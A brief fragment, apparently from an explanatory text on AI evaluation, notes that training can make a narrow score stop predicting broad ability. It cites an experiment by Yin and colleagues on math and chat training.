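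Training can also stop a narrow score from predicting broad ability. This happened in Yin and colleagues' experiment with math and chat training, and more exact coding tests would not have revealed the difference.
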